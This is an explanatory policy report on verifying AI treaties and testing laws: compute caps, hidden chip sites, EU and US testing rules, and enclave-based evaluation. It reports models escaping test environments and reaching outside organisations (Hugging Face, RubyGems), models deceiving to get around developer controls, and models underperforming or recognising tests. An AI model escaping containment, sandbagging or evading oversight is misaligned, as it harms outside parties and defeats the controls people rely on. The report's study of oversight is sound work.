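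These conclusions cover only technical feasibility. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments carry out the controls properly, and they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's compliance. Legal and commercial obstacles might stop a scheme well before technical ones did.

They worry most about hidden capacity. They use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, while 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. In a separate project limited to large, visible sites, Epoch located facilities holding only 15% of all the chips.

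Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but a very high one. If each chip matched an H100, a million could reach 10^27 FLOP in a month. They would also draw about a gigawatt, so they would be extremely difficult to hide in one place. Smuggling makes the chips even harder to count. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s had probably already entered China illegally.

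Satellites can find some sites that paperwork misses. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that they can reliably detect sites only down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Cooling equipment gives away a site of that size. The machines could fit in a building with a floor area of about 2,000 square metres, but the building would need cooling towers of a kind rarely seen on small buildings. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with no distinctive exterior.

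The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is weak. It comes from one image classifier, a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres from above. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true detection limit could lie anywhere in that range or, with better methods, below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do more.

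Electricity records add some information if the local utility cooperates. A steady 10-megawatt load is noticeable, but factories, cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres also produce one. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit every data centre above 10 megawatts, but there are too many above 0.1 megawatts to visit, and millions of other businesses use a similar amount of power.

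These limits apply only to sites whose owners have not tried to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government actively conceals a site, nobody can rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end of that range would be difficult to achieve. They call this part of their analysis under-investigated. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judged the seabed a possible hiding place, but a less likely one than an underground or disguised site on land.

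Such a site could break the 10^24 FLOP cap within days, before anyone had reason to look for it. To break a cap of 10^27 FLOP, it would have to run for between 9.5 months and eight years. During that time staff might reveal the site, suppliers might notice unusual orders, and broken parts would need replacing. A high cap is therefore much easier to verify, but it permits far more powerful models, and nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

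If the controls on new chips worked, the inspectors' job would get easier over time, because hidden sites could not get new ones and AI chips typically last only a few years. Governments would need to search hardest when the treaty began, and Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to start locating data centres before then. They think large secret state facilities probably did not exist in 2025.

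### Why the cap would have to fall

A fixed cap gives less protection every year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a cap of C₀ is right today, the cap that gives the same protection after t years is

C(t) = C₀ ÷ 3^t

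Starting from 10^24 FLOP, the cap would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years, an amount of computation that a hundred H100s could do in 11 days. After a little over four years it would reach 10^22, below which the draft now requires no oversight. The draft sets the cap at 10^24 partly to leave a margin for more efficient training. If the trend held for a year after the draft's publication, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 with roughly 10^24 FLOP by November 2026, leaving no margin between the cap and that model.

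Progress can also come in jumps. By the same 2024 estimate, the invention of the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that would leave the parties little time to react.

The cap itself would do little to slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible even if each research team had been limited to eight H100s, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, included only published experiments, so the research used more compute than he counted. But researchers under a cap would probably waste less. His result is the best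 evidence for the draft's separate restrictions on research, since it suggests that limiting chips alone would leave much of this progress unaffected.

Distributed training also weakens the cap, because it makes the size of any single site less important. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study from the same institute as the draft, Rahman (2026) calculated that a developer could exceed 10^24 FLOP using clusters that each fall below the 16-H100 limit, and recommended a memory limit and systematic chip tracking. The draft's definition of a cluster includes a memory limit for this reason. Chip tracking matters more, because a developer who spreads training across many sites still needs a large total number of chips, even if no single site looks suspicious.

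More efficient chips would also let the same capacity fit into a smaller building that uses less power. All these trends affect the search for hidden sites first. Chips that are already monitored or tracked remain so when the cap falls, but each reduction means that even smaller hidden sites become worth finding. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection of hidden capacity is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as the cap comes down.

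Most proposals provide for regular revision. According to Scholefield and colleagues, one from 2023 would have governments meet at least once a year, and the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest reviews as often as every couple of months. Under the Scher draft, the technical body tests models trained within the limits to see what a given amount of compute can now produce. Its director can then lower the cap at once if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China agree to keep it. Either government could withhold agreement because its companies were doing well under the old cap.

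### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to the treaty is that it would forgo the benefits more capable models might bring. Scher and colleagues accept this, and also that the treaty would hurt the AI industry and financial markets and give up the American lead in AI. They reply that people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones, and that racing towards superintelligence carries a far greater risk. Their argument depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. They treat a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task. A reader who puts the risk at one in ten thousand could reasonably reject the treaty, especially since the halt might last for decades.

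Some critics would prefer a short pause, or one that begins later, when the danger is clearer. The authors answer that nobody has a reliable way to see the danger coming. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, the parties would also have to control how people run it, which requires much more intrusive monitoring than limiting training does. The authors accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty without a fixed end because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to make superintelligence safe, and governments could lift the restrictions early.

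The treaty would also concentrate power. It would gather most AI chips into sites that governments monitor, place researchers under surveillance and give two countries control over the rules. Scher and colleagues respond that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in charge of a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards. Their answer is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less persuasive to a country such as India or Brazil, which would have to accept inspections and research bans under rules it could not vote on. Other parties may recommend amendments, but only the Council can adopt them, and it does not have to admit new members.

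The authors call bans on research controversial and normally a bad idea, and say they propose this one only because limits on compute would otherwise fail. They point to American law on nuclear secrets, which since 1946 has restricted certain information from the moment anyone creates it, even a private individual. Nobody has settled whether that rule is constitutional. AI methods are also harder to contain than weapon designs were in 1946, because researchers have published many of them and millions of people have some relevant training. The authors hope that most researchers would obey the law, and that driving the work out of universities and companies would slow it considerably. That seems plausible for large projects, but less so for work that a state sponsors in secret.

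The draft acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for such a treaty did not exist. Trump rejected stifling regulation in a speech in Shenzhen a year later, which suggests that it still doesn't. The draft argues that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and it sketches a gradual route. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and research on verification, then open secure channels, exchange confidential lists of data centres and warn each other before major training runs. Binding caps would follow only after both had tested the methods for checking them. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps, though neither government has presented it as a first step toward limiting training.

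Moving slowly also has risks. Scher and colleagues warn that with each year of delay, more chips end up in more places, and that governments that come to see superintelligence as a strategic prize may start building data centres in secret. Any register of chips would then start with more of them missing.

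## Adversarial testing before release in European and American law

The draft treaty would stop companies from training the most powerful new models, while testing laws allow the training but require companies to look for dangerous behaviour in the model and act on what they find. The European Union has had such a law for some time, and since August 2026 it has been able to punish companies that break it. The United States has a voluntary federal scheme, a bill in Congress that would make outside checks compulsory, and several state laws.

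### Which models Europe covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI mainly as a product on the European market. For general-purpose models, it places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples such as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear incidents, and loss of control.

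Article 51 presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to notify the Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold based on its training data, number of users, autonomy and access to tools, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, which reproduces the legal text. This makes the rule harder to evade than a simple cap, because the Commission may still designate a model whose developer deliberately stopped training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider.

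*Article 55* gives the developers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which must include adversarial testing, and document the work;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

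The article does not specify how long testers must spend attacking a model or what result counts as a failure. The phrase "state of the art" lets the standard rise as methods improve, which suits a law meant to last for years, but it also leaves companies and regulators much room to disagree about what the standard requires.

### What the Code of Practice adds

A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, supplies some of the missing detail. Under Article 55, a developer can rely on the Code to show compliance until a European technical standard replaces it. A developer that does not sign must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

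Signatories to the Code promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, not just before launch, and to continue developing, selling or using it only if they find the risks acceptable. They also report to the AI Office on each model. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including any part it played in building, supervising or testing other models, and outline how the company plans to develop it over the next six months. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes these commitments.

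The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the model, as well as the company's own staff. A company can skip this step if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception could become the usual practice, because few organisations have people who can test a model for both hacking skills and knowledge of biological weapons. The AI Office has been working out what "qualified" and "independent" should mean, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop it held on the question.

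Each company writes its own risk limits into a safety framework, and the Commission can challenge them. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a common limit.

### The Commission's powers and its first inquiries

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers under Article 91 of the Act and evaluate a model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for a risk to be reduced only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million.

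Rejecting a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is punishable in itself, according to Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web. Baker and colleagues proposed the same principle for data-centre records. Under this principle, the regulator does not have to prove that the company was hiding something dangerous. Previously, the Commission had to negotiate, and it waited months before Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to share its Mythos model.

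Until August 2027, the new powers do not cover models released before 2 August 2025, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025). The AI Office is also small. Shortly before the powers began, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

The United States may also retaliate if the EU enforces the AI Act. Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the US administration might treat enforcement as another attack on American business (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). A treaty would have an advantage because the United States would have agreed to the rules in advance.

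The Commission's first inquiries into individual companies concern tests that went wrong: OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in its first round of requests to leading developers, the Commission asked, among other things, whether they run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

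On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

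An earlier incident showed how much the system relies on companies to report incidents themselves. In May OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to send the report the Act required. The Commission's scientific advisers have since warned that many other incidents may be going unreported.

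### Whether the law reaches an unreleased model

The outcome of the inquiries may depend on when the Act starts to apply. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before that point. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test.

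A Commission official, who spoke to Euronews anonymously, accepted part of this argument. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

That interpretation would let the Commission act on the known breaches, but it is a poor rule for preventing others. A company with weak containment would break no rule until a model got out, so with luck it could escape scrutiny. The Commission made a broader claim to Tech Policy Press, saying that a developer's duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. The two positions are compatible if the company eventually sells the model, because the Commission could then examine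 its earlier handling of the model. They leave open what happens to a model that never goes on sale.

This gap matters in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI's technical report found that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the breach. Andrš (2026) points this out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and argues that companies cannot assume such models are outside the Act.

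Pistillo sets out one way the EU AI Act could cover models that a company uses only internally. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU. Under one of the Act's recitals, the official explanations attached to the law, a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. On this view, a company can trigger the duties by using a model without selling it. But the same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A recital also cannot override an article, and Article 2 refers only to "placing on the market" for general-purpose models. The amended Act of July 2026 still has that wording, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

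Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a developer builds and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests frontier models, thinks this exemption is narrow because a company that uses a model to develop its next product also has a commercial purpose. He compares the AI Act with the EU's chemicals law, which treats work as scientific research only if it involves less than one tonne of a substance a year and takes place under controlled conditions. By that standard, a small, contained experiment would be exempt, but a test that let an agent reach the public internet probably would not. However, the AI Act does not define scientific research, and a court could reject the comparison. Pistillo presents the whole question as open.

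A testing duty that applies only at release would not cover much of the time a model is in use. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Companies usually have their most capable models in-house first, and can give them access to computing power, source code and security systems to help build the next generation. A company could also keep its best model for its own use indefinitely.

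### Voluntary review in Washington

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It sets up a scheme in which developers may give US government agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release, according to Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's survey of policy in Washington. The government uses classified benchmarks of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. The order expressly does not create a power to require a licence or approval before release.

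Government testers have some advantages over private ones because they may know about secret weaknesses in military or civilian systems and can test for them without disclosing them to the company. But a company can decline to take part, or release the model despite a worrying result. The scheme also selects models by their cyber abilities, so a model unusually helpful for making a biological weapon might not qualify.

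The secrecy would also make it almost impossible for a treaty partner to check an American promise to continue the scheme. China, for example, could not tell from the published order which models were covered, whether a company had taken part or what the agencies had found.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated 22 July 2026 and introduced by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would create binding duties covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and training with rewards, so developers could not stay below the threshold by counting those stages separately. The threshold is ten times the European one, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed risky under European law but would fall outside the American bill.

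The bill has two tiers, based on a company's revenue and its spending on AI development over three years:

| | Revenue above | AI spending of at least | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $50 million | $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual outside audit |
| Very large developer | $5 billion | $10 billion | The same, plus assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

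The annual audit covers whether the company followed its own framework, while the assessment covers whether the framework, the company's monitoring and its safeguards are good enough. A company falls into a tier only if it meets both financial conditions, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research but sold nothing would avoid these duties, even though it would be the kind of company that does not release its models.

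For the companies it covers, the bill addresses internal use more clearly than the AI Act does. These companies must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally or release it. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and storing a model. Its critical safety incidents include loss of control and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, except in a test designed to provoke such deception.

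The bill also includes a standard for acceptable risk. A company's safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Congress would set this standard, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for the assessments. Each independent verification organisation would propose its own methods, which the Under Secretary would have to find adequate before granting a licence.

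The formula is less exact than it looks, because its result can depend on a difference in probability that no current test can reliably detect. Suppose a model is expected to bring $300 billion in benefits. An assessor who sees a 1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe calculates an expected loss of $100 billion and approves the model. Another who sees a 5% chance calculates $500 billion and rejects it. The bill also does not say whose benefits count. A foreign government might see most of the profits going to American companies while its own citizens shared the danger.

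The licensing rules are better designed. A verification organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company ignored. This gives assessors a strong reason to report problems in writing. The bill also provides a way to seek a court order, so a judge would decide whether to stop a company.

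The bill would weaken over time because the Under Secretary may raise its compute threshold but not lower it. At the rate of efficiency improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model three years later with about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Only Congress could lower the threshold to cover such models.

### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have acted before Congress. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It also requires them to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, a duty that the EU's AI Act does not state expressly. New York passed a similar law.

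The Illinois legislature went further in May 2026, passing the first state requirement for annual independent audits. The governor said he would sign the bill, which takes effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and protects whistleblowers. It covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty, which Mintz puts at $3 million per violation, is small for them. These state laws may not last, as a draft that Obernolte released in June with the Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

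### What an outsider can check

A company with a legal duty to test might skip the test, do it badly, or ignore the result. The European and American laws give outsiders different ways to find out.

| | Did the test take place? | Was it competent? | Did the result affect the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Commission can demand the records | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; Commission can run its own tests | Signatories promise to stop if risk is unacceptable; Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
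| Executive Order 14409 | Agencies know, if the company takes part | Depends on the agencies; benchmarks are secret | Company decides |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Annual audit | Licensed organisation assesses the largest companies | Company decides under its framework; court order possible |
| California and New York | Published frameworks and reports | No compulsory outside audit | Company decides under its framework |
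| Illinois | Annual audit | Auditor checks safety practices | Company decides under its framework |

Whether a company tested its model can mostly be checked from its records. A company could forge a test log, but more employees would have to take part in the lie than if it kept quiet about a bad result. It is harder to judge whether the testing was competent, because a failure to find dangerous behaviour may mean that the testers were unskilled or made too few attempts, or that the model detected the test.

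All these laws are weakest on the last question, how much risk is too much. If testers found that a model would help plan a serious cyberattack in 4 attempts out of 1,000, European law would require the company to record the result and address the risk, but no article sets an acceptable rate. The FRONTIER Act at least requires companies to identify their risk thresholds in a published framework, so an outsider could compare the result with what the company had promised. But the bill also allows a company to change its framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. A company could therefore fail a test, loosen the threshold and release the model before publishing its reasons.

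### Costs, paperwork and published weights

AI companies have repeatedly complained that the European rules slow innovation and make them hire lawyers instead of engineers. Testing takes time, particularly if outsiders need weeks with the finished model. But the AI Act does not require companies to wait for official approval, and the American review lasts at most a month. The FRONTIER Act reserves its most demanding assessments for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, so even a $10 million assessment would cost them at most 0.1% of that spending. A stronger objection is that competitors abroad do not have to wait, which is a reason to put the testing duty in a treaty.

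A more serious worry is that companies will learn to satisfy the auditor without making their models safer. An annual audit against a company's own framework makes this more likely, because a vague framework is easy to follow. Minimum requirements help, and so would letting evaluators try attacks the company had not seen in advance. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares of a related problem: a company facing market restrictions can reply that it has shut down the offending model and now uses another. He would rather regulators specified the safeguards they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

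None of these remedies can recall published weights, and people who have downloaded them can train the model further to remove its safeguards. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* that the EU has few ways to verify what open-source developers declare, and that developers based abroad face no real consequences for ignoring the EU.

Testing before release is most valuable for models whose weights will be published, because it is the last chance to act. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing a model's weights as a change that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, even if the company has already offered the model online. A treaty could go further and require a period of online service first, so that problems would appear while the company could still switch the model off. Open-source developers would object that this favours companies rich enough to run such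 a service. Governments could respond by applying the rule only above a high compute threshold, or by providing the service themselves.

### Clauses a treaty could borrow

Several of these provisions could go into a treaty with little rewriting:

- Count the compute from all rounds of training, as the FRONTIER Act does, and let officials designate dangerous models below the threshold, as the EU does.
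- Treat a refusal to provide records or access as a breach in itself.
- Require incident reports within 72 hours, including incidents during testing.
- Bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the company, and revoke their licences if they miss serious failures.

The treaty would need a new rule on when models must be tested. Europe's jurisdiction depends on a model entering its market, so European lawyers are arguing about when that happens. Treaty partners could instead require tests at fixed points during training, and again before a company gives a model to employees outside the team testing it. Inspectors who knew how a data centre divided its time between training and use might notice if a company was running an untested model heavily, but a small group using one quietly would be much harder to detect.

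Companies should also have to file their risk thresholds before testing begins and keep them fixed until they have reported the results. This would stop a company from choosing its thresholds after seeing the results, though it would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Governments could then negotiate a few common limits where they share an interest, such as limits on AI help with biological weapons, and leave the weighing of benefits to national law.

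Confidentiality would be more difficult. Article 55 protects any trade secrets that a company gives the Commission, but a treaty would require some of the same evidence to go to a foreign government. The Chinese government would also have little reason to trust an evaluator whose licence depended on the US Commerce Department. The two governments could jointly approve each evaluator, but they would also have to agree on what it could take into the building and what it could report afterwards.

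## Testing another state's model without taking its weights

Under a treaty, an American evaluator might have to test a Chinese model, or the reverse. The developer would refuse to share the model's weights, and the evaluator would refuse to share its test questions about making weapons or breaking into computers. Neither side would trust the other's claim about which model was being tested.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined this case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later published the draft treaty. They conclude that engineers have nearly solved the problems of identity and secrecy in theory, at least for basic tests, but that today's chips may not be secure enough for states to use these solutions with each other. Designing tests that measure the danger is a scientific problem that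 will take longer to solve.

The developer's government would have to put each model above a compute threshold through agreed tests before wide use, and again after significant changes.

### Proving that the tested model is the one in use

A developer that feared restrictions could submit a weak model and deploy a stronger one. Inspectors could detect the switch by comparing hashes:

1. During the test, a trusted execution environment produces a signed hash of the weights and the code that runs them.
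2. Once the model is in service, the servers produce signed hashes of what they are running, and the inspector checks that these match.
3. To connect the model to a declared training run, inspectors re-run parts of the training and compare the final weights with the ones in service.

*Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), describes a signed public record that ties the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions to the final score. People who later use the model can get a signed statement with each answer, showing that the answer came from the model that received that score.

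The prototype ran a small open model on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.8 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected AI chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. AI chips with sealed environments should be far cheaper to use. The model also had to be compressed to fit, and the compressed copy scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version, so a treaty should require testing the full model.

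Companies often modify a model between outside testing and release, which would change its hash. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a tamper-resistant record of every change, so that a developer could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. This would avoid repeating every test after each change. But further training can remove safeguards, so even a small change to the weights should trigger at least a short new test. The hash should also cover the standing instructions and filters around the model, which can change its behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

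A hash mismatch would be an unusually clear breach. The treaty could require the operator to take the model out of service until it passed a new test. But hashes don't protect against a model that a developer never submits. Scher and Thiergart expect intelligence agencies to notice many powerful systems through their economic effects, but not necessarily those that a government uses for AI research or hacking. Finding those would depend on accounting for the computing time at known sites and searching for hidden sites.

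### Keeping the weights and the questions secret

In 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried out a joint test inside the sealed environment of an Nvidia H100. They used harmless stand-ins for their secrets: GPT-2 for the model, and five rows of a biology dataset for the questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

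1. Each side supplies an invented copy of its secret files in the same format, so that a researcher can write the test program without seeing the real ones.
2. Both sides read the program and sign their approval.
3. Each side can check a signed statement about the software in the sealed environment.
4. Both send their encrypted files. The program runs, the approved recipient gets the result, and the environment shuts down and erases what is left.

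The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, and the machines ran for only 71 seconds of that. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run, and rival governments would take much longer to agree.

A later pilot used real secrets. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the research institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. This is probably the closest anyone has come to the testing a treaty would require, because a government body tested a foreign company's proprietary model. But the tests ran in Google's cloud, and nobody involved was trying to cheat.

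Between rivals, the location of the machines would matter a great deal, because whoever hosts them can attack them with laboratory equipment. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia did not design its sealed environment to resist advanced physical attacks. A Chinese host could try to steal the American weights, and an American host could try to steal the Chinese test questions. Using a data centre that both sides had verified would reduce this risk.

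Choosing the chip is also difficult, because each government would distrust a sealed environment made by the other's companies. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the test separately on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the result from the hardware it trusts. This makes a false result harder to pass off but a leak more likely, because the secrets are in several environments and an attacker needs to break into only one.

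The test program needs limits, because a dishonest tester could write one that hides pieces of the weights in its results. If the program may report only pass or fail on each of 3,000 questions, its output can carry at most 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes, of a model that might fill a terabyte. Full answers would reveal much more, and a tester who collected millions of them could train a competing model on them.

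In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), Canada's AI Safety Institute gives two reasons to protect the questions. Some contain detailed knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks, and a developer who has seen the questions can train a model on them, which makes the score meaningless. The institute recommends that evaluators describe how they built and checked a dangerous set of questions, possibly with invented examples, but withhold the real ones. A tester could also give the developer a hash of the questions before seeing the model, to prove later that nobody changed them afterwards.

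This secrecy makes grading less accurate, because if nobody may read the answers, another model has to mark them. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) compared two such models with human graders. The models' grades differed from the humans' in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language, and were usually too lenient. A few graders approved by both governments could mark a sample of the answers inside the building, though this would let some people see them.

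### Getting the model to show its full ability

Companies usually want their models to score well, but a developer facing a limit on dangerous abilities would want a low score. It could get one by withholding the best ways to prompt the model or by training the model to do badly. The model might also underperform without being told to.

Evaluators use the term capability elicitation for drawing out what a model can do. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government testing bodies, warns that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about its abilities. It recommends adjusting prompts over successive runs, for example to reduce refusals, and recording each change.

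Stronger tests, such as training a copy of the model further to remove its refusals or examining its internal activity, need more access. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells sealed computing, describes a design that would allow limited access to a model's internals while controlling what leaves the environment. But both sides have to approve the code before it runs, which makes it hard for a tester to follow up an unexpected result. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors working inside a trusted data centre may be more practical for such tests.

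Whether a test reveals a dangerous ability also depends on the number of attempts. In July 2026 British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ten tries at a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It succeeded once, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. If the model's true success rate is 10%, testers would see no successes 90% of the time with one try and 35% of the time with ten.

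An agreement could require developers to hand over their test results and most effective prompts, and protect employees who report that their company held something back. These measures would catch a careless or divided company more easily than a disciplined state programme. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that a reliable way to prove that testers had drawn out enough of a model's capabilities might take one to five years to develop, and warned that such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

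### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean trials the bound is 0.001, so there could still be about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Testers would need about three million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million. 3,000 trials may be plenty if a failure would only cause an embarrassing answer, but they are far too few if it would help somebody make a biological weapon.

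The same rule applies to tests of ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 achieved no full exploits in 41 hacking tasks, while leading American models succeeded in 20. If the tasks were a random sample of similar targets, Kimi K3 could still succeed on about 7% of such targets despite failing all 41.

Test questions are rarely a random sample of what users will ask, and 3,000 versions of the same ten questions provide much less evidence than 3,000 different questions. Attackers search for phrasing that works and repeat it, so a failure that is very rare in random testing could become common once somebody publishes the method.

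Scores other than zero need similar care. In the Canadian institute's example, a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly has a 95% range of 74% to 89%. If a treaty set a limit of 85%, that result would not show whether the model's true score was above or below it. Drafters could require the top of the range to stay under the limit. Developers would then have a reason to allow more testing, because more questions narrow the range.

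Even a precise score doesn't settle the political question of whether keeping it below some limit deals with the danger. Baker and colleagues point out that governments would need a separate analysis to decide that.

### When the model recognises the test

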